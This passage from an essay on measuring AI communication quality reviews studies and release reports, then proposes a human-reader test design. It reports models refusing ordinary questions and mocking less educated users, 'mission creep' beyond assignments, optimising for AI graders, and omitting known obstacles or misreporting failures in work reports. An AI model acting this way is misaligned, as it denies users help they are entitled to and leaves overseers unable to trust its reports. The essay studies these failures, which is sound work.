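These biographies hardly affected GPT-4, although it lost two or three points with some others that described less educated users. Llama 3 did worse with any of these biographies than with none. It scored lower for the less educated Iranian than for the more educated one, but higher for the less educated American than for the more educated one, so the extra text itself may have reduced its accuracy. Claude 3 Opus showed the clearest effect of education, especially for the Iranian user. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were almost equally accurate without a biography, so an ordinary benchmark score would not have revealed this difference.

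Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals. It declined to answer 10.9% of questions for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It told a user from a Russian village that a question about ovulation had nothing to do with his interests, which included fishing and old cars. The researchers judged the language condescending or mocking in 43.7% of its refusals to less educated users. Claude clearly adapted to the user's biography, but it did so by withholding the answer or imitating broken English.

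Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, and the researchers acknowledge that the biographies written by a language model were caricatures. All three models are also old. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) provide newer evidence that doesn't depend on biographies in *Lost in Translation*. They took real requests for help with writing, had a model translate the Chinese ones into English at different levels of fluency, and gave 34 open-weight models a sample of 5,000. An AI grader compared each response with a good translation of the original request.

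The models mostly didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes, but weak organisation or vocabulary in a request led to similar weaknesses in the response. Zhou and colleagues rated several aspects of fluency from 1 to 4. Each extra point on one aspect raised the quality of the response by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, so going from the lowest to the highest level would add roughly 0.1 to 0.4 points. The effect is modest, and part of it may come from meaning lost in the less fluent translations. But it could affect a user in every conversation, and the people who need the most help with their English would get the worst drafts.

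### Whether readers can just ask for a simpler version

Readers can say when an answer is too difficult, so perhaps a model doesn't need to get the level right the first time. Panigrahi and August had 16 people, mostly with a background in science or engineering, explore unfamiliar topics using both an ordinary chatbot and one with a slider for complexity. Seven typed in the level they wanted without being told to. Thirteen liked the slider, which suggests that readers value being able to choose, although ten said the five levels should differ more.

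Asking for a simpler version also changes the text in roughly the right direction, since GPT-4 used fewer uncommon words in its simpler explanations. However, those explanations were already written for a requested level, and half of them seemed to suit a different one. Panigrahi and August also told the models exactly which readers to write for. The objection therefore applies more to complaints about a model's default answer than to these two studies, which tested how models respond to the kind of request the reader is supposed to make.

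Readers also have to know that they need a simpler version. A patient who comes away believing that she is 90% likely to be ill has no reason to ask for one. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, even explanations of wrong answers made people much less interested in asking a follow-up question. Readers who do ask spend extra time getting an answer that a better-informed reader gets immediately. Zhou and colleagues make this point about non-native speakers, who may need several more messages to reach the same result.

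How people ask may also matter. "Use everyday words and explain any medical terms" describes the text, while "I left school at 14" describes the reader. A model like Claude 3 Opus might respond to the second request with a less accurate answer or a refusal. Poole-Dayan and colleagues didn't compare the two kinds of request, so their study only gives a reason to be cautious about the second.

The system in *No Reader Left Behind* (2026) uses simulated readers to find unknown terms, missing context and confusing sentences in a summary, then revises the text. Human annotators preferred its summaries in 55% to 76% of comparisons. Simulated readers can help here even though GPT-5 could hardly play a weak student, because spotting a technical term that needs a definition is much easier than reproducing the mistakes of someone who doesn't know it. A simulated reader could flag the word "prevalence"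 for the patient and still miss that she has confused the chance of a positive test with the chance of being ill.

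## Reports from users of released models

People who use a model for their own work can notice problems that no simulated reader would look for. They also try new models within days of release, while many of the experiments with human readers used models from 2024 or earlier. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is a useful case because it did very well on benchmarks but disappointed many of its users.

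### GPT-6.2 Astra's scores and reception

*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review by a writer who covers AI releases, collects Astra 6.2's benchmark results. Astra matches Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's model for the hardest tasks, on Epoch AI's index, where Fable had just set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Fable leads at its most expensive setting and ties Astra at 62 one setting lower. Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup.

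Another benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks Astra first overall but reports that it was weak at software engineering.

Mowshowitz nevertheless reports that feedback on Astra was mostly negative. He thinks the model can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. He finds it very useful for tasks that need little interpretation. He also describes "mission creep", where the model goes beyond its assignment.

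Only part of this complaint concerns communication. Audience calibration requires working out what someone wants, so a model that is bad at this will often explain the wrong thing, though it may do so very clearly. If the gardener asks how to turn her hydrangeas blue and gets a clear plan for replanting the whole border, the model has misjudged what she wants, but its prose is fine. Mowshowitz's description is better evidence of poor judgement than of confusing sentences.

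One GDPx result seems to contradict him. Astra scored 37.6% on the benchmark's alignment tasks, compared with 9.3% for Fable 5.2, the previous best. SemiAnalysis, the company behind GDPx, attributes much of the gain to healthcare and insurance tasks in which Astra asked for permission before acting. A model that asks first shouldn't be prone to mission creep. Mowshowitz thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which could make it look more careful in a test than it is at work. The difference may also come from the tasks, since a medical record calls for more caution than a messy spreadsheet.

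### "Nice to work with"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly agreed with the critics. In a launch post that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that the company had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with" and would prioritise this in upcoming releases. This is strong evidence that a problem exists, because a company has little reason to advertise a fault in a product it is launching. But Altman didn't specify whether the problem was the models' tone, ignored instructions, answers that are hard to follow or something else, so the post is weak evidence about explanations in particular.

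He also wrote that the models' abilities were extraordinary even if using them took a little extra work, which benchmark scores leave out.

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Those tokens usually include the model's reasoning as well as its answer, so the answers users read may not be any shorter.

OpenAI tells developers that GPT-6.2 Astra writes more concisely by default and suggests that they reconsider prompts containing "be concise" (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*). The advice makes sense for apps built on earlier models. Suppose an older model answered a typical question in 120 words, and a developer's instruction to be concise cut that to 60. If the new model writes 60 words without the instruction, and the instruction still halves the length, the app's users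 now get 30 words. Those shorter answers may leave out a step that readers need.

Some complaints about a new model could therefore come from old prompts, which developers could fix quickly. Others could come from the model's default style. Clark and colleagues showed that a length penalty can teach a small model to drop words that help readers, but OpenAI's guidance doesn't establish that OpenAI trained Astra this way or that Astra's shorter answers are harder to read.

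### Praise for the previous version

GPT-6 Astra, released about two months earlier, got a warmer reception for its writing. At launch, OpenAI quoted a manager at Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, who found the model's reports clearer and more concise. It also quoted someone at the trading firm Jane Street, who said developers could follow the model's communication more easily. OpenAI chose these quotations, so they show that some expert users were pleased but not how many.

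On the version of the Intelligence Index that OpenAI cited, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.9. The customers may have noticed an improvement that barely changed this average. Other scores rose much more. On AutomationBench, a test of office work, the score went from 18.1% to 41.4%, so a buyer who looked at that test would have expected a big change.

*Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*, an independent review by the newsletter company Every, was also favourable on the whole. Every's staff wrote that GPT-6 Astra had given them writing, consulting work and designs they wanted to keep. But they preferred Fable 5.1 for complicated apps, and found that Astra often added text and interface elements that the task didn't need. OpenAI had said it trained the model to include only the context that matters. Both accounts could be accurate, since a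 model may write concise reports and still add unnecessary text to apps.

If these impressions are typical, benchmark results improved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra while users became less satisfied. But different people reviewed the two versions, and Mowshowitz had serious reservations about the first one too.

### What complaints can establish

If a user posts an answer to complain that it is confusing, and other readers can't follow it either, then the model has produced at least one confusing answer in ordinary use, whatever its benchmark scores. It is much harder to find out how often this happens, because users choose whether to post.

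Let *f* be the fraction of users who have a bad experience, *p* the chance that one of them posts about it, and *q* the chance that a satisfied user posts. Then

share of posts that are negative = *fp* / (*fp* + (1 − *f*)*q*).

Most posts about a model can be negative even when most of its users are satisfied. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users have a bad experience and 10 of them post about it, while only about 5 of the 950 satisfied users post. Two-thirds of the posts would be negative, although 95% of the users were satisfied. The same calculation applies to any collection of reactions, including the one behind Mowshowitz's judgement.

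Complaints can also make a problem look smaller than it is, because users can only report failures they notice. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, as summarised in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's tests found that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Users would often miss these omissions. Suppose a programmer asks a model to repair a login page, and the model can't run one of the tests. A report that doesn't mention the test it couldn't run is shorter and easier to read, so the programmer might well prefer it. She might discover the problem only weeks later, when a customer can't log in, and she would then probably complain about the code rather than the report.

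OpenAI found the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. A model's honesty about what it can do is evidently separate from its openness about what went wrong, and a new version can get worse at one without users seeing any difference in the prose.

Complaints are even weaker evidence about causes. OpenAI may have changed the training data, the rewards, the default answer length and the instructions in ChatGPT between the two versions. To show that training for capability made the explanations worse, someone would have to compare models that differ only in that training, as Kirchner and colleagues did on a smaller scale with school mathematics.

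Anthropic's latest release is a reason to doubt that high benchmark scores and clear communication always conflict. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic as reporting that testers found Fable 5.2 and its sibling Mythos 5.2 clearer than earlier models in the same families. Fable 5.2 also set the record on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic is describing its own product and probably would not have published the opposite finding. Still, its report is consistent with measurements by Clark and colleagues, in which another recent Claude model, Opus 5.5, used plainer wording than its predecessor.

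### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Employers can judge a model more systematically by giving it the same work as their staff and holding it to the same standard. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* how Epoch AI did this in October 2026 with six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The score is the share of rubric items that the work satisfies, based on the criteria that would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

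Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two highest-scoring models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both averaged 65%. They stress that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work the two models produced. In November, Hong (2026) published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra.

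| Model | Month of test | Epoch AI's benchmark index | Score on Epoch AI's own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | October | Above 166 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | About 174 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | About 82% |

In October, the OpenAI model was ahead on the index, but the two models were level at work. In November, the two were far apart at work despite being level on the index. The index was a poor guide to both comparisons, although two pairs of models are a small sample, and any benchmark has the most difficulty comparing leading models because they fall within a narrow range of ability. The averages are also sensitive to single tasks, since a 50-point change on one of the 11 tasks moves the average by 4.5 points. Comparisons between the two months are even less precise, because Epoch AI drops tasks that models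 have mastered.

How much of the 17-point gap reflects worse writing depends on how many of the rubric items concern writing. If they make up a fraction *w* of the total, and every item counts equally, then

overall gap = *w* × gap on writing items + (1 − *w*) × gap on other items.

Suppose *w* is 20%. If the models were equally good at everything else, the gap on the writing items would have to be 17 / 0.2, or 85 points, so Fable 5.2 would have to meet nearly all of them and Astra almost none. If the gap were the same for both kinds of item, writing would account for only 3.4 of the 17 points. Writing could therefore explain the whole gap only if it made up most of the rubrics or if Astra wrote much worse than Fable 5.2.

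The faults that Epoch AI describes suggest that poor judgement was a large part of the problem for the models in general. On research tasks, Hong found that they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. The last is a failure of communication as well as research, because readers with limited time need the important result first, and a writer who doesn't know which result is important can't put it first.

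In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The report was readable, but this mistake in judgement made its conclusion wrong, and clearer prose would only have helped readers absorb the error.

Fable 5.1 failed to communicate in a more obvious way. Given many examples of Epoch AI's house style, it designed a graph too crowded with information to get its point across, while a human designer made a simple one. Fable 5.1 was much worse at deciding what to leave out of a chart than at drawing one. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because the model could usually do it acceptably at the first try.

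Epoch AI graded the work by hand, and an AI grader might have reached different conclusions. In the November test, models preferred their own output to better work by people.

### AI-written proofs

When a reader rejects a research report, it can be hard to tell whether the content or the writing was at fault. The two are easier to separate in mathematics, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. As with grading a benchmark answer, the result doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the argument easy to follow.

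If "even" means leaving no remainder when divided by 2, Lean can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even with a single command, "omega". This command runs a built-in procedure for whole-number arithmetic. A teacher would instead write the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and point out that their sum is 2(*m* + *n*). Both proofs are correct, but a student who reads only "omega" learns that the theorem is true but not why.

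Research proofs can have the same problem on a much larger scale. *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic published a Lean proof by a Claude model that VP ≠ VNP. This is the algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question. Roughly, VP covers polynomials that a computer can evaluate with a manageable number of additions and multiplications, VNP covers a broader class, and the theorem states that some polynomials in the broader class can't be evaluated that efficiently. Anthropic posted the proof before mathematicians had checked it. Lean checks only the formal statement it is given, so mathematicians still had to confirm that this statement captures VP ≠ VNP. They also had to work out which idea the proof depends on and whether they could use it elsewhere.

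A written account can help them with that, and developers can publish several kinds. For each of two results by GPT-6 Astra on prime numbers, OpenAI released a proof, an abridged record of the model's reasoning and material for verification. One result is that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, which improves on earlier bounds of 246 and then 240.

These texts suit different readers. Someone who only wants to rely on the bound of 186 needs the verification material. A number theorist who hopes to lower it further needs to know which step produced the improvement and what stops the method from going below 186. The record of the model's reasoning might show her where the idea came from, but she might also have to read through failed attempts. If she can't find the decisive step in any of the three texts, the exposition is inadequate for her purpose, even though the proof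 is correct.

Her complaint would be easier to interpret than one about Astra's reports at work, because her difficulty couldn't come from a hidden error. But the proof might be hard to follow because the mathematics is hard, and specialists often need months to absorb a difficult proof written by a person. If she understood a second write-up of the same argument much faster, the original writing was probably the problem.

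## How to design a test of communication quality

A test of models can scale up the number theorist's comparison of two write-ups of one proof. If several models explain the same facts and the tester randomly assigns readers to explanations, any difference in what readers understand afterwards comes from the explanations or from random variation.

*KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) comes closest to such a test. The researchers asked 30 undergraduates six questions on each of 30 research topics. The students then read a paper's abstract, a news article or a post on X about the topic, and answered the same questions again without the text. The study compared formats, but most of its procedure would also work for comparing models.

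### The procedure

The organisers write a fact sheet on each topic and have experts verify it. For the medical test, the sheet would state how common the illness is, how often ill and healthy people test positive, and the conclusion that a positive result means about a 9% chance of illness. Every model receives the sheet and a description of the reader, and writes an explanation. The sheet reduces the disadvantage for models with little medical knowledge.

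Models can still misstate the facts, so someone has to compare each explanation with the sheet. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues used software that split the original text into separate claims, looked for each one in the new version and weighted the errors, counting an added falsehood four times as much as the loss of a specific detail. Explanations with errors should stay in the trial, because users would receive them too, but the organisers should report the errors separately.

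The organisers should write the questions from the fact sheet, before they see any explanation. Soós and colleagues based their questions on the abstracts, which may have given the abstracts an advantage over the posts.

Next, the organisers recruit readers at stated levels of knowledge, such as adults without medical training and nurses. They question each reader beforehand to find out what that person already knows. An "I don't know" option, which Soós and colleagues included, separates a patient who has no idea what her result means from one who has a false belief to give up, such as being sure that she is 90% likely to be ill.

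Asking readers the same questions before and after they read shows them what to look for. *Practice Less, Explain More* (2026), a study of calculus students, avoided this by using a different but equivalent quiz each time. Test organisers could also let some readers skip the first quiz and check whether their later scores differ from everyone else's.

Random assignment can let each person read texts from several models. Soós and colleagues divided their students into three groups and the topics into three blocks. Each group read a different format in each block, so everyone read all three formats and nobody read about the same topic twice. If the groups read different models' texts instead of different formats, the organisers can compare each reader's results across models. Readers shouldn't know which model wrote each text.

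Readers answer the questions after the text is removed. Guidroz and colleagues tested original and simplified texts with and without the text visible during the questions. Accuracy fell by up to about nine points when people couldn't look back, but the advantage of the simplified texts stayed at about four points. Removing the text may therefore have little effect on a ranking, but it stops people from searching for answers instead of reading, which became a problem with long texts in the researchers' pilot studies. Leaving the text visible would be more realistic for instructions that people keep in front of them, such as how to treat a hydrangea.

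### Three kinds of question

Recall questions test whether the reader remembers facts from the text, such as how many of 1,000 people have the illness. Application questions test whether the reader can use the explanation on a new case. Suppose that in another town, one person in 10 has the illness. Of 1,000 people there, 100 are ill and 90 of them test positive, as do 81 of the 900 healthy people. A positive result therefore means about a 53% chance of illness. A reader who only memorised the 9% from the text will get this wrong.

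The distinction between recall and application questions matches psychologist Walter Kintsch's established theory of reading, which *Evaluating Adaptive Personalization of Educational Readings with Simulated Learners* (2026) uses to model students. In this theory, readers form a "textbase", a record of the statements in the text, and a "situation model", which combines those statements with what they already know. Recall questions mostly test the textbase, while answering application questions requires the situation model.

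Some application questions should leave out information needed to answer them. *Practice Less, Explain More* asked students whether a function had a well-defined slope at a point, but didn't give them enough information to tell, so the right response was "Not enough information". For the medical test, the organisers could describe a second test that catches 95% of cases and ask what a positive result means. Someone who has understood the explanation will notice that the question omits the share of healthy people who test positive.

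The third kind of question tests whether readers can detect a planted error. The reader gets an explanation of a new topic by the same model, and this time it stays on the screen. In half of the explanations, the organisers have replaced the conclusion with a wrong one and left the reasoning alone. If the medical explanation now ended with 19% instead of 9%, a reader who had the counts could catch the mistake, but most readers of the shorthand version couldn't. The score is

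detection = share of wrong conclusions rejected − share of right conclusions rejected.

Readers who reject 70% of the wrong conclusions and 20% of the right ones score 0.50. Readers who reject everything or accept everything score 0.

To measure audience calibration, the test should also have each model write a version for each kind of reader and give some readers a version meant for someone else. If laypeople learn much more from the version for laypeople than from the one for nurses, and nurses learn at least as much from their own version in less time, the model has adapted usefully. If the versions work equally well for everyone, the changes in wording didn't help.

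| Measure | Part of communication quality |
|---|---|
| Recall | Clarity: whether readers worked out what the text says |
| Application to a new case | Clarity, and whether the content is enough for the reader to use |
| Detection of a planted error | Clarity of the reasoning, as opposed to the conclusion |
| Results with the reader's own version, compared with another reader's | Audience calibration |
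| Reading time, among texts that lead to similar understanding | Concision |

The questions also have to be hard enough to reveal differences between explanations. In *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026), students who read varied explanations got 88.8% of multiple-choice questions right, and those who read generic ones got 87.8%. The advantage of varied explanations was larger on open-ended questions, at 7.74%. But Guidroz and colleagues found free-text answers unreliable because many of their online participants wrote too little to judge. For paid online readers, the best default is probably difficult multiple-choice questions, with a small bonus for each correct answer to discourage rushing.

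### Scoring the gain

A reader who starts at 80% can improve by only 20 points, while one who starts at 20% can improve by 80. Normalised gain corrects for this by dividing the improvement by the room for improvement:

gain = (after − before) / (1 − before).

Soós and colleagues credit the measure to Richard Hake, who used it in 1998 to compare physics courses. If readers of one model's explanations go from 40% to 70% correct, they have learned half of what they didn't know, so the gain is 0.30 / 0.60, or 0.50. If readers of another model's explanations go from 40% to 58%, the gain is 0.18 / 0.60, or 0.30.

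The formula works poorly for people who already know a lot. It is undefined for someone who starts at 100%, and someone who slips from 90% to 80% gets −1, enough to cancel out two other readers' gains of 0.50. The result also depends on whether the organisers average the readers' gains or calculate one gain from their average scores. If one reader goes from 20% to 60% and another stays at 80%, their individual gains are 0.50 and 0, which average 0.25. Their average score rises from 50% to 70%, which gives a gain of 0.40.

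The choice of formula can decide a close comparison. In a second experiment, Soós and colleagues compared news articles from two systems. The raw improvements were 44.6 and 45.7 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = .695). The normalised gains were 0.719 and 0.777, a difference that was just significant (*p* = .048). The organisers should therefore choose the formula before they see the data, and publish the raw scores as well.

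### Gain and reading time

The first experiment by Soós and colleagues shows what would happen if models were ranked by gain divided by reading time. The last two columns are calculated from their averages.

| Format | Correct after reading | Improvement | Reading time | Normalised gain | Improvement per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post on X | 48.6% | 26.7 points | 36 seconds | 0.34 | 44 points |
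| Abstract | 75.2% | 54.0 points | 92 seconds | 0.69 | 35 points |
| News article | 80.3% | 58.6 points | 168 seconds | 0.75 | 21 points |

The posts score much higher on improvement per minute, although their readers still got more than half the questions wrong. Readers learn the first few facts in a text quickly, so dividing improvement by reading time favors texts that stop there. A patient who has to follow medication instructions needs all of them and would gladly read for another minute.

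Reporting learning and reading time side by side avoids this. If one model's readers learn at least as much in less time, that model communicates more efficiently. If they learn more but take longer, the choice depends on what the reader needs. The news articles and abstracts didn't differ significantly in how much students learned, but the articles took nearly twice as long to read. On these figures, the abstracts were more concise for STEM undergraduates, though people without that background might not get through an abstract.

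For some uses, the organisers can set a minimum score, such as 90% correct on questions about a drug's dose, and compare reading times only among the models that reach it.

### How many readers the test needs

Suppose readers of one model answer a share *p*₁ of questions correctly, and readers of another answer *p*₂. If every reader answers a single question, the number of readers each model needs is about

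*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The square of their sum is 7.84, so comparing 60% with 70% requires 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353 readers per model. Comparing 65% with 70% requires 7.84 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or about 1,372. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of readers needed, which is a problem for comparing leading models.

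Readers can answer more than one question, but twelve answers from one person carry less information than one answer each from twelve people, since a good reader tends to do well on all of them. If *ρ* is the correlation between two answers by the same person, and each person answers *k* questions about one model, the number of readers becomes

*n* × [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] / *k*.

*ρ* can be estimated from the experiment by Guidroz and colleagues, who collected 49,582 answers from 4,563 people in six groups, or about 11 per person. Accuracy was 44.3% with the original texts and 48.2% with the simplified ones, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.6 to 6.3 points. By a rough calculation, an interval of that width implies a *ρ* of about 0.15.

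If each person reads output from both models, general reading ability affects both results equally and cancels out in the comparison. The total number of readers needed is then about *n*(1 − *ρ*) / *k*, where *k* is the number of questions about each model.

| Correct answers | One question each | 12 questions, each person reads one model | 12 questions per model, each person reads both |
|---|---|---|---|
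| 60% and 70% | 353 per model | 78 per model | 25 in total |
| 65% and 70% | 1,372 per model | 303 per model | 97 in total |

These savings assume that one model's advantage is the same for every topic, but a model may explain medicine well and finance badly. The simplified texts improved accuracy by 14.6 points on biomedical articles but by only 3.5 on legal ones. Suppose two models differ by five points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points across topics. The organisers then need about 7.84 × 10² / 5², or 31 topics, even with unlimited readers. This is feasible, since Soós and colleagues used 30, but the result of a test with four topics could depend mostly on which topics the organisers picked.

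A mixed-effects model handles all of this in one analysis. It is a regression with separate terms for the sources of variation:

logit P(correct) = language model + score before reading + reader + topic + question + (language model × topic).

The reader, topic and question terms are random effects, meaning the analysis treats these 97 readers and 31 topics as samples from many possible ones. The last term allows a language model to do better on some topics than on others. Without such terms, the software would treat every answer as independent and report far too much certainty. For example, the second experiment by Soós and colleagues produced 7,680 answers from only 640 pairings of a person with an article, on 20 topics.

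Participant pay for such a trial can be modest. Soós and colleagues paid online participants about $20 an hour. At that rate, a person who reads four topics, two from each of two models, would earn $8 if each topic takes six minutes, including both quizzes. Paying 97 people would cost less than $800, and comparing nine models with a common reference would cost about $7,000. Recruitment fees, expert fact-checking, the planted-error questions and each additional kind of reader would add to this.

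### Whether simulated users can replace people

A simulated user is a language model that plays the part of a reader, and it can finish the test in minutes. Results so far are discouraging, at least for simulated users that rely on role-play alone.

Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with simulated patients, who consulted the same chatbots as the real participants. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% and less than 34.5% for people. Their results also varied far less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

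Simulated patients' results also predicted real patients' results poorly. Where simulated patients did 10 points better at choosing the level of care, real patients did only 2 to 3 points better on average, with wide margins of error. The two groups' results at naming conditions were unrelated.

Training a model on human conversations can make it better at simulating users. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate the users in ChatBench, using the conversations about 237 of the questions, and tested it on the other 159. Before the training, the simulated users failed to reproduce human mistakes. The training raised the correlation between simulated and real accuracy across questions from 0.41 to 0.63 for users of GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for users of Llama-3.1-8b.

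A much simpler method did almost as well for one of the chatbots. The AI-alone score, with free-text answers, had a correlation of 0.61 with the real results for Llama-3.1-8b and 0.49 for GPT-4o. The test used new questions but the same two chatbots as the training data, so it doesn't show that a trained simulated user can predict how people will do with a newly released model, as a routine test must.

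#### Newer checks against real people

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared simulated readers with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 on questions about short texts. The pupils got about 69% right. Six language models told to answer like a typical fifth-grader, who "may not always answer correctly", got between 96% and 99%. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any of the models did.

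The researchers then limited what the simulated readers could remember by having the language model read the text, note at most four facts and answer from its notes alone.

| Simulated reader | Gap from pupils' average, role-play only | Gap with limited memory | Correlation with pupils on which questions are hard, role-play only | Correlation with limited memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.9 points | 3.7 points | 0.24 | 0.30 |
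| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.5 points | 3.1 points | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.7 points | 12.9 points | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.8 points | 9.1 points | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The memory limit brought the averages much closer, but the simulated readers still struggled with different questions than the pupils did. By comparison, two halves of the real pupils agreed on which questions were hard with a correlation of 0.90. A simulated reader can therefore make as many mistakes as a pupil but for different reasons, and a test of explanations depends on why readers make mistakes. The two more capable models in the table were also less realistic, so progress in AI may not solve the problem.

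Soós and colleagues found much the same with their simulated reader. A language model that simply answered the questions got 91.6% right and never said "I don't know", while people got 35.2% right and chose that option 24.1% of the time. With a memory limit, several reader types and an explicit "I don't know" option, the simulated reader still got 52.9% right. When it instead gave a probability for each possible answer and the software picked one according to those probabilities, its results were much closer to people's, with 38.2% right and 30.8% "I don't know". It also ranked the two article systems in the same order as people did, but it only weakly predicted how much people would learn about any one topic.

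*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how 451 people and 31 simulated users dealt with the same customer-service agent. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated users were too cooperative and gave complete information too early, whereas a real patient may forget to mention that her headache came on suddenly, which makes her much harder to help.

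Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, provide a useful standard for judging the errors of simulated users. In an earlier experiment, people had seen the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Wang and Hu tested how well simulated users reproduced the differences in reliance between subjects such as mathematics and law. The best simulated user was off by 8.3 percentage points on average. Repeating the experiment with new people would give an expected error of 3.5 points, and assuming no difference between subjects would give an error of only 4.6. All the language models tested were fairly old open models, but a newer simulated user should at least have to be more accurate than the assumption of no difference.

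The most favourable result comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which covers mathematics tutoring and document writing. Simulated users with detailed profiles of real people rated AI assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.7. Simulated users are therefore promising for predicting what users will think of an assistant, but this result doesn't show whether they can predict what users will understand.

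#### Correcting simulated results

A simulated user can rank models correctly despite its errors if they are the same for every model, but they probably depend on the writing. Suppose people score 70% after reading model A's plain explanations and 55% after reading model B's dense ones. A simulated user that reads dense writing easily might overestimate A's score by 5 points and B's by 25, giving 75% for A and 80% for B and ranking the wrong model first. More runs wouldn't correct the ranking, because they would have the same bias.

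Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, explain how to use simulated answers without this bias. One method, prediction-powered inference, starts with a sample of people and uses simulated answers only to adjust it:

estimate = human average − *λ* × (simulated average for the same people − simulated average for a larger group).

Suppose 200 people answer 62% of questions correctly. Simulated versions of them get 80%, while simulated versions of 5,000 people from the same population get 78%, which suggests that the 200 were slightly better readers than average. With *λ* set to 1, the estimate is 62 − (80 − 78), or 60%. The simulated users score too high, but this error cancels out because it is in both of their averages. If the simulated answers predict people's answers poorly, the software sets *λ* near 0, so they have little effect on the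 estimate.

Simulated decisions have added little to human ones so far. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to adding at most 1,275 human decisions, an increase of about 13%. In another study, the increase reached 14%. At that rate, a trial that would otherwise need 97 readers could use about 85. The method also requires people who have read the model's output, so it can't estimate a score for a release that nobody has tested.

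### Objections to measuring communication

Communication quality depends on the reader, so test designers should publish a separate score for each stated audience. A hospital can then look at the results for patients, and a software company at those for programmers. Anyone who wants an overall number has to say how much weight each audience gets.

Results for one audience may not carry over to another. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), people learned a problem-solving strategy with or without explanations. Brief explanations by experts helped learners who had done well at the start, but longer AI-written ones gave no advantage over learning alone, even though AI graders had rated them more highly. These subgroup comparisons were exploratory, but they are a reason to recruit more than one kind of reader.

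Simulated users represent some groups better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared success rates in customer-service tasks for real and simulated users. The simulated rates were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Anyone who uses simulated readers should therefore check them against real readers separately for each audience.

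A more serious objection is that a test that supplies the facts to be explained doesn't measure how well the model chooses what to say. That choice is a large part of communicating well. The stroke patient, for example, wanted to know about returning to work. The basic test leaves this choice out so that it can measure explanation separately from knowledge.

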